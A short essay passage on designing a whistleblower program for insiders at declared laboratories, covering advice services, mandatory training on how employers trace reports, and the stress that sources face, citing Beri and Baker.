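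An insider needs all this advice before she makes contact, because contact is itself a risk. Beri and Baker recommend an advice service for people who are unsure whether to report, and mandatory training so that staff know the program exists. Warnings about identification are safer in the training than in the advice service. If every engineer at every declared laboratory is taught how employers trace reports, nobody there has to look it up, and knowing about it would not make anyone a suspect. Engineers whom a violator hires from outside that system would miss the training, so the inspectorate should also publish the advice where they would come across it in their ordinary work.

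Many sources will be in a poor state to make decisions when they read a page of probabilities. In a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers that Beri and Baker cite, half reported health problems from stress, such as panic attacks and insomnia. Talking to a lawyer will help someone in that condition more than the page will, if the lawyer has no connection to her employer and she can meet them without leaving a record at work.
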